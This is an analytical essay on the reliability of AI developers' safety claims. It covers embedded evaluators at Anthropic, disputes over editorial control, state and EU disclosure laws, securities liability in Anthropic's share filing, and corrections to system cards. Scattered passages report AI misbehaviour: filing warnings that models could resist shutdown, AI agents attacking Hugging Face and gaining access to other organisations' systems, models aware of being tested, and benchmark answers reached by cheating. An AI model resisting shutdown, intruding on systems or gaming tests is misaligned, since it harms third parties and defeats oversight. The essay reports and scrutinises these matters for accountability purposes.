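Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, especially auditors who also work for competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them. The full report could go to the board and sometimes to regulators, and the public could get a shorter version. These measures are a good way to get evidence to auditors, but they do less for outside readers, who may again receive a conclusion without the evidence.

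A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for favourable treatment. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They recommend accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. Government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

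Some critics think that private auditors will always have conflicts of interest and that only state regulation will work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that these critics point to similar problems in accounting. Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record, but they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise or move quickly enough. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in who does the auditing.

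In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the responsibility on developers and advises companies not to release products they aren't confident in. This advice is reasonable, but outside reviews exist because the public can't tell whether a company's confidence is justified. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability.

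### Accenture and METR inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced that the first would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

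Accenture already had a large business built on Anthropic's products. The two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). If Faculty's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could damage a product that their parent company, Accenture, helps clients use.

On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It might also fail the PCAOB's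 reasonable-investor test for auditors, since many investors who knew about the joint business group would probably doubt its impartiality.

According to AFP, Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so other evaluators could contradict Faculty's findings. Accenture is also so large that Anthropic is unlikely to provide most of its income. But the pressure on an evaluator depends on how much the people involved would lose by publishing bad news, and some of Accenture's managers have a lot to lose because the firm has a dedicated Claude practice.

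METR's access to Anthropic is the other main test of the idea. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team must also keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

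METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to Tom's Hardware, it relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less next time.

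Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators, METR and Accenture, and agreed the terms with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluation but warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight.

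### Who decides what an evaluator can publish

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time.

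The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed their account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full texts, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there had been major redactions.

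Ten days after the date the sources gave, Anthropic published a system with three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began here with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
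- The highest tier has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is in this tier.

METR's terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise. SecureBio's do not, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding them after the review. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers can't rule out that Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one, even if Anthropic never uses that power. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a veto in October, and state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change, apart from small edits after its feedback. That is reassuring about their review, but it is not evidence about reviews that a company has stopped, which readers never see.

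Redaction rights are milder than a veto, but how much they restrict evaluators depends on how the contract defines confidential information. Reuters saw one contract that barred evaluators from publishing such information without the company's consent. If the definition covered everything an evaluator learned inside the company, the evaluator could publish its conclusion but almost none of its evidence. Anthropic described the redactions it can require from METR's embedded team as narrow. METR's November review describes a much broader right to redact any non-public information. The two pieces of work may have had different terms, which could explain the difference.

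Confidentiality terms also matter when an outsider investigates an incident. METR examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public needs to understand how those agents behaved, but much of the detail could count as confidential under a broad contract. By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedding evaluators.

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Readers can already check reviews for this openness. If a review doesn't say whether anything was redacted, they can't tell whether the company removed nothing or didn't let the reviewer disclose the redactions.

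### The White House accord

The US government has also encouraged outside auditing without requiring it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

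"External auditor" could describe an accounting firm that examines a company's controls, an evaluator that tests its models, or a team like METR's that works inside the company. When a signatory names its auditor, readers will need the scope of the work, the standard the auditor followed and the terms for publishing the result to tell which of the signatory's safety claims an outsider has checked.

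## Legal responsibility for safety statements no auditor has checked

Nobody can enforce the White House accord in court, but a developer that publishes a misleading safety statement can face penalties under state, federal and European law, even if no auditor has read the statement. This gives readers some reason to believe unaudited safety documents, because the company's lawyers have probably read them and a lie could be expensive.

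The law is still a weak substitute for an audit. An auditor looks for errors before readers rely on the document, but a state attorney general usually gets involved only after someone else has found one. Several of these laws also excuse honest mistakes, which can include a false figure that everyone at the company believes because a test was badly designed.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when a model needs more protection, and how they secure its weights. They must also follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with their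 reasons, within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a system card, which may therefore mix legally required disclosures with voluntary material. The company does not have to mark which is which.

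A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer could break these bans in a blog post or an interview, as well as in the required documents. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

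Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. Readers would get the wrong idea of the danger if staff had removed the hardest requests after seeing the results, or if they had used a scoring rule that experts later found too generous. The company would struggle to claim good faith in the first case, but the exception would probably protect it in the second.

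SB 53's ban on false statements also doesn't cover every claim about safety. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A false claim that only 0.3 percent of conversations involve misuse might fall outside the ban if most of the misuse was ordinary fraud.

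Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $1 million every eight minutes. A court could find several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but the fine alone would not deter a company of that size.

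SB 53 improves the chances that someone will find a false statement. It protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A developer can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published version.

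Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely, so large developers will have to publish mostly the same kinds of documents in both states. Under the RAISE Act, they must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

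The attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Older articles give $10 million and $30 million, the maximums in the bill the legislature passed in 2025, before the amendments.

Readers benefit mainly from having a second enforcer. A developer that published one misleading framework for both states could face enforcement by both attorneys general, and New York's new office may develop enough expertise to notice technical problems. But neither state requires a practitioner to give assurance on the published documents.

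### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, and must give information to companies that build on the models. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

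Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and a Model Report for each model. The Model Report contains the company's test results, its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and any available reports from independent evaluators.

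The public may see much less than a European regulator does, because signatories promise to publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The regulator may therefore know about a poor test result that the public summary leaves out. It can ask the company about the result but must keep the company's information confidential, and it does not approve a report merely by receiving it.

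Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. Its 2026 revenue had already reached $33.24 billion by September, so a fine in 2027 could be about $1 billion.

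These fines cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, as well as breaches of a provider's other duties. Unlike California's law, the Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. It gives developers a strong financial reason to be accurate with the regulator, but public readers benefit mainly if a company's published statements match what it tells the regulator.

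### Audits under Illinois' SB 315 and two California bills

Annual audits are due to begin in 2028 under Illinois' SB 315. How much assurance these audits add to a system card will depend on what the auditor's conclusion covers. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires a biological weapons test before release, the auditor would check that staff ran the test and acted on the result. In an audit of the published documents, the auditor would also have to check that the system card reported the result correctly and left out nothing important.

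An auditor who checks a developer's compliance with its safety framework will read many of the records behind its safety documents, and may notice that a published figure is wrong. But a clean conclusion on compliance is not assurance that the figure is correct. Readers should assume the audit covers only compliance unless the audit report gives a conclusion on the safety documents themselves. A developer can also comply fully with a weak framework.

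The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage that the model caused. This would have encouraged developers to submit to outside checks, but injured people could have lost a claim because a certifier was too lenient.

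AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Readers could then identify an auditor, though enrolment would not prove that the auditor was competent. Legislators amended both bills after introducing them, so anyone citing one should check which version they are using and whether it has become law.

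### Anthropic's share offering

A developer that sells shares to the public faces much larger claims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, contains both audited financial statements and a description of the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the filing's length as 335 pages.

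The October filing was legally a draft, and its cover warns that the information is incomplete and may change. The cover also states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff review these filings and ask for changes, but a company can't cite that review as approval of its safety statements.

Anthropic confidentially submitted the first version of its registration statement on June 1 and amended it five times before filing it publicly, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The first public amendment, on November 2, replaced the half-year figures with figures to September 30. The company would have needed the newer figures anyway if the registration took effect on or after November 13, when the June figures would generally have become too old.

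The amendment still left out the price and the number of shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a price range on November 10, fixed the price at $83 on November 18 and began trading the next day. Investors' main claims depend on what the registration statement contained when it took effect, so a quotation from the October version needs checking against the final prospectus.

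### Which parts of the filing an auditor covers

SEC rules require an independent accountant to audit the annual financial statements in a registration statement. This requirement applies to the 2025 figures, including revenue of $4.59 billion and a net loss of $41.9 billion. The auditor's opinion covers the statements and their notes, but not the explanations management adds when it repeats the numbers elsewhere.

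The interim statements are unaudited, according to a note in the November amendment that Rijo quotes. The third quarter's $16.96 billion in revenue and $567 million operating loss therefore have less independent support than the figures for 2025. An accountant may have reviewed the statements, which would give limited assurance, but a reader would need to find the review report to know.

The auditor gives no opinion on business metrics, although some are calculated partly from audited revenue. Anthropic, for example, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. It also reports about 900 percent net revenue retention, a measure of how much existing customers increase their spending. The underwriters may ask accountants to compare some of these metrics with company records for a comfort letter, which investors won't see.

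One of the metrics is also a claim about what AI can do. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. To check this, a practitioner would have to settle two questions that a financial auditor has no reason to settle: how to treat code that a person edited after Claude wrote it, and whether to count lines or contributions.

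The safety narrative has the least connection to the audit. In it, Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown". It also admits, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, that it makes judgement calls about releasing models and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

| Part of the filing | Example | Auditor's opinion | Defence for directors and underwriters if it is wrong |
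|---|---|---|---|
| Annual statements | Revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 | Yes | They had no reasonable ground to doubt the figure, and did not doubt it |
| Interim statements | Revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | No, though an accountant may review them | They investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it |
| Business metrics | More than 11,900 large customers | No | The same as for interim statements |
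| Safety narrative | Safeguards may prove inadequate | No | The same as for interim statements |

### Liability under the Securities Act

The defences in the table come from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the company had to disclose or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed, the underwriters, and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of the document.

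Directors and underwriters can normally rely on an expert for the part of a prospectus that the expert certified, but they must show that they investigated everything else. The auditor is responsible only for the certified part and must show a reasonable investigation of it. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court treated only the audited figures as the work of an expert, so the directors couldn't use the auditor's report to excuse errors in the rest of the prospectus. Under an SEC rule, a review of interim figures doesn't count as expert work either, so directors and underwriters must show that they investigated those figures too.

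Directors, banks and lawyers give the unaudited parts of a prospectus more attention than they give an ordinary system card, so someone has probably asked for evidence behind the safety statements. But their aim is to avoid liability to investors, and most of them know little about testing AI models.

Under Section 11, the company, unlike its directors, can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith or investigated carefully. Suppose Anthropic had copied a refusal rate from a system card into its prospectus and the rate later proved wrong. The company could avoid a penalty under SB 53 by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but it could still owe investors compensation for the same statement under Section 11 if the error was material to them.

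An outside evaluator could in principle take on an auditor's role. Section 11 covers anyone whose profession gives authority to a statement, including accountants, engineers and appraisers. If METR agreed in writing to be named as having certified a passage about a model's risks, investors could sue METR over that passage. Few evaluators seem likely to accept that liability.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Claims under Section 11 could in theory reach roughly that amount at most, but in practice they would be much smaller. A person who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and later sold at $60 would have lost $51.50 a share, but could claim at most $23, because only losses below the offering price of $83 count. The company could reduce this further by proving that something other than the misstatement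 caused the fall.

Investors suing under Section 11 must also show that they bought shares issued under the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* in 2023. This could be hard in Anthropic's case because, The Tech Portal reports, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. A buyer on the open market may not know whether their shares came from the offering or from an employee. Someone harmed by an AI model who owns no shares has no claim under Section 11.

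### What auditors do with a prospectus

ISA 720, which was written for annual reports, doesn't apply to securities offering documents, including prospectuses. The exclusion makes sense because national securities laws already set duties and liabilities for people who contribute to a prospectus. Also requiring the auditor to read the rest of the prospectus under ISA 720 could conflict with those laws or lead investors to think the auditor had taken responsibility for the whole document.

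For registration statements, US auditors follow PCAOB standard AS 4101 instead of AS 2710. A company needs the auditor's written consent to include the audit report in its registration statement. The auditor also reads the relevant parts of the prospectus to check that the company's use of the auditor's name doesn't suggest more responsibility than the auditor accepted.

The auditor's work continues after the audit report because the auditor must defend the audited figures as of the date the registration takes effect. The auditor reads the entire prospectus as close to that date as practicable and asks executives whether anything has happened that materially affects the accounts. Anthropic's auditor would therefore have read the warnings about blackmail and existential risk, but for the purpose of protecting its opinion on the accounts. If a passage described a costly safety incident, the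 auditor would ask whether the accounts needed to reflect it, but would have no duty to find out how the model had behaved.

Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it will have to file annual reports, and AS 2710 will require its auditor to read any safety statements in them.

### How far to trust the risk factors

Risk factors are an unusual kind of safety statement because a company lowers its legal risk by admitting more. Courts are less likely to find that investors were misled about a danger if the prospectus clearly warned them of it. Length is therefore poor evidence of candour. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, but Anthropic's pages also cover staffing and regulation.

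Because the company is trying to sell shares, it also has a reason to play down the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company did so by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as routine. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to anyone other than investors. That focus follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which has to cover what matters to a reasonable investor. A harm that fell entirely on other people might not have to be disclosed.

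Specific admissions are the most useful part. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This matters to anyone reading reassuring test results in a system card, because the same company wrote the warning under stricter liability.

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a claim on these grounds against Alphabet, which had warned about possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found. Anthropic warned investors that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems. It had already reported four such incidents, so a careful reader would check whether the filing discloses them alongside the warning.

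The November 2 amendment contains a harder case. Rijo quotes new wording in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Three days later, METR's November review found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July.

This doesn't show that the filing was misleading. Whether the threshold has been met is partly a matter of judgement, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* in 2015 that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The wording "may imminently" would be hard to defend if Anthropic's own measurements had clearly exceeded the threshold, but it could be a fair summary if its researchers disagreed. An investigator would need the internal measurements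 and the final prospectus, in case the wording changed again before November 18.

Earlier drafts are even weaker evidence. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes a 261-page September version in which Anthropic described models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission is important, but a reader should confirm that it appears in the final text before citing it as something Anthropic told investors.

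### System cards and promises outside the filing

A company can incorporate another document into its registration statement by reference, which makes that document subject to Section 11. Form S-1 allows this only for companies that have already filed an annual report with the SEC, and only for their SEC filings. Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time, so it could not have incorporated its system cards, risk reports or Transparency Hub this way. Linking to a web page from the prospectus can also make that page part of it, so most companies state that their websites are not part of the prospectus. Readers can search Anthropic's final prospectus for "website" to find any such statement.

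An SEC rule also lets a company preparing a share offering keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives customers without that counting as an offer. A system card for a new model would probably qualify if the company had issued similar cards before. Investors who bought shares after reading a card that contained an error would then have a much weaker claim than if the error had been in the prospectus.

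Investors can still sue under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, which can cover statements outside official filings if they mislead people who trade the company's shares. But investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss, so a developer would not normally be liable under the rule for an honest error in a system card. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, though it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

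Broad promises are hard to enforce under these rules. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe. The message was not in the registration statement. To win a fraud claim over it, an investor would probably have to prove that Amodei didn't mean it when he wrote it, and courts often treat general assurances as too vague to mislead anyone. SB 53 might apply because the promise concerns how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, but California would face much the same difficulty. If Amodei had written that Anthropic would delay any model that failed a named test, a regulator could later check whether it had done so.

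## How accurate unaudited AI safety documents have proved

A false safety statement can lead to fines or lawsuits only if someone notices it. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders and developers found quite a few faults in published safety documents. Most were small and did not change the company's conclusion. The main exception is a risk rating that Anthropic revised in August 2026, after discovering that one of its safeguards had been off for eleven months on one route to its models.

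### What developers leave out

The broadest evidence on omissions comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

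The fall may exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators more demanding and added four companies new to the index, including the two that scored lowest.

The index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a developer could score well by publishing a lot of wrong information. But it suggests that many gaps in disclosure are avoidable. When the researchers asked developers for information for the 2024 edition, the companies released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not previously made public.

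Many of the indicators have little to do with danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is more specific about what is missing. It says many model reports lack enough detail on how the developer ran the tests, what the results were, and how those results led to a judgement about the model. Suppose a developer writes that its model scored 60 percent on a virology test and is therefore below the threshold for concern. A reader would need to know how many attempts the model had, whether the developer had switched off its safeguards, and what a human expert would score. *STREAM* relies on earlier studies for this criticism and does not count how many system cards have each gap, but the criticism matches Samadi's finding that much of the process from test to conclusion stays inside the company.

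Information about what happens after a model's release is also scattered, and few customers would gather it all before choosing a model. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They examined how 13 providers share usage data, support research on social effects and report incidents.

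### Eleven months without the biological filters

Researchers can score only the omissions they know to look for. The most important omission from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was something the company apparently didn't know about.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations with Claude and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, which disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to test and rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

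Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message people had sent on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did little harm, although staff would not have read a dangerous conversation that the model failed to flag.

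Anthropic still changed its February rating. It wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk at the time had been low rather than very low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) specifies that this rating concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered gaps of this kind.

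An auditor might have missed the problem too. Sampling the classifiers' logs to test the claim "our classifiers check all conversations" would not have revealed it, because the affected conversations were not in those logs. The auditor would have had to list every route by which anyone could reach the model and test each one.

Anthropic knew about some other omissions when it published the August report. It had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft. Claude called the section candid overall, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of one of the incidents that revealed most about the model's behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them,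 but did not rewrite the text. Claude is not an independent reviewer, but its criticisms are fairly credible because they count against its developer, which accepted them.

### Corrections that developers have published

Anthropic includes a changelog at the front of its system cards, so its mistakes are easier to find than those of a company that replaces a file without comment. A developer with no published corrections may have corrected its documents without saying so.

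Most of Anthropic's corrections are minor. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after an improved check for cheating found three more answers the model had reached by unintended means. The same kind of check lowered its score on another test by 0.1 percentage points. Both changes made the product look slightly worse, which suggests Anthropic was trying to get the figures right. However, it rechecked only the best of the BrowseComp results for a single copy of the model, so the others may have the same problem.

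Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publishing it. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also changed its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. An outside group's report is therefore a safer source for its findings than the developer's summary, even if the summary is recent.

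A correction can also change what a score means without changing the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed a limit of a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for one test, but the company had given the model an unlimited token budget.

The corrected error most likely to mislead a hurried reader was in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. For 16 days in June, the summary gave the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary without changing its assessment. The error had made the model appear more dangerous than the company believed.

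A mistake in the February risk report looked less innocent. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had originally given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question. The other 15 staff put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50 percent, some of them only after the follow-up.

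METR expected Anthropic to correct this. The correction would not change the conclusion, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, though mainly because of evidence from outside the report. The survey would have been weak even with an accurate count. Its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

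| Document | What Anthropic corrected | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Some test scores, by less than a percentage point | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | A misattributed quotation and an outside group's findings | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 system card | The token limit in one test | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | A risk rating in the summary, from "low" to "very low" | No, the detailed assessment already said "very low" |
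| February 2026 risk report, on automated research | A survey non-answer counted as a "no" (METR expected this correction) | No |
| February 2026 risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | The missing classifiers on contractors' platforms | Yes, from "very low" to "low" |

### Scores that depend on how the test was run

A developer can report a result correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of what its model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two correct scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions.

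The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

The two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 percent. Across all six settings, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and were at least 96.7 percent with the adapter. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

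OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

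ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to how customers use OpenAI's products. Mixing them causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent used scores from different harnesses. The outlet admits that it made this comparison too. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

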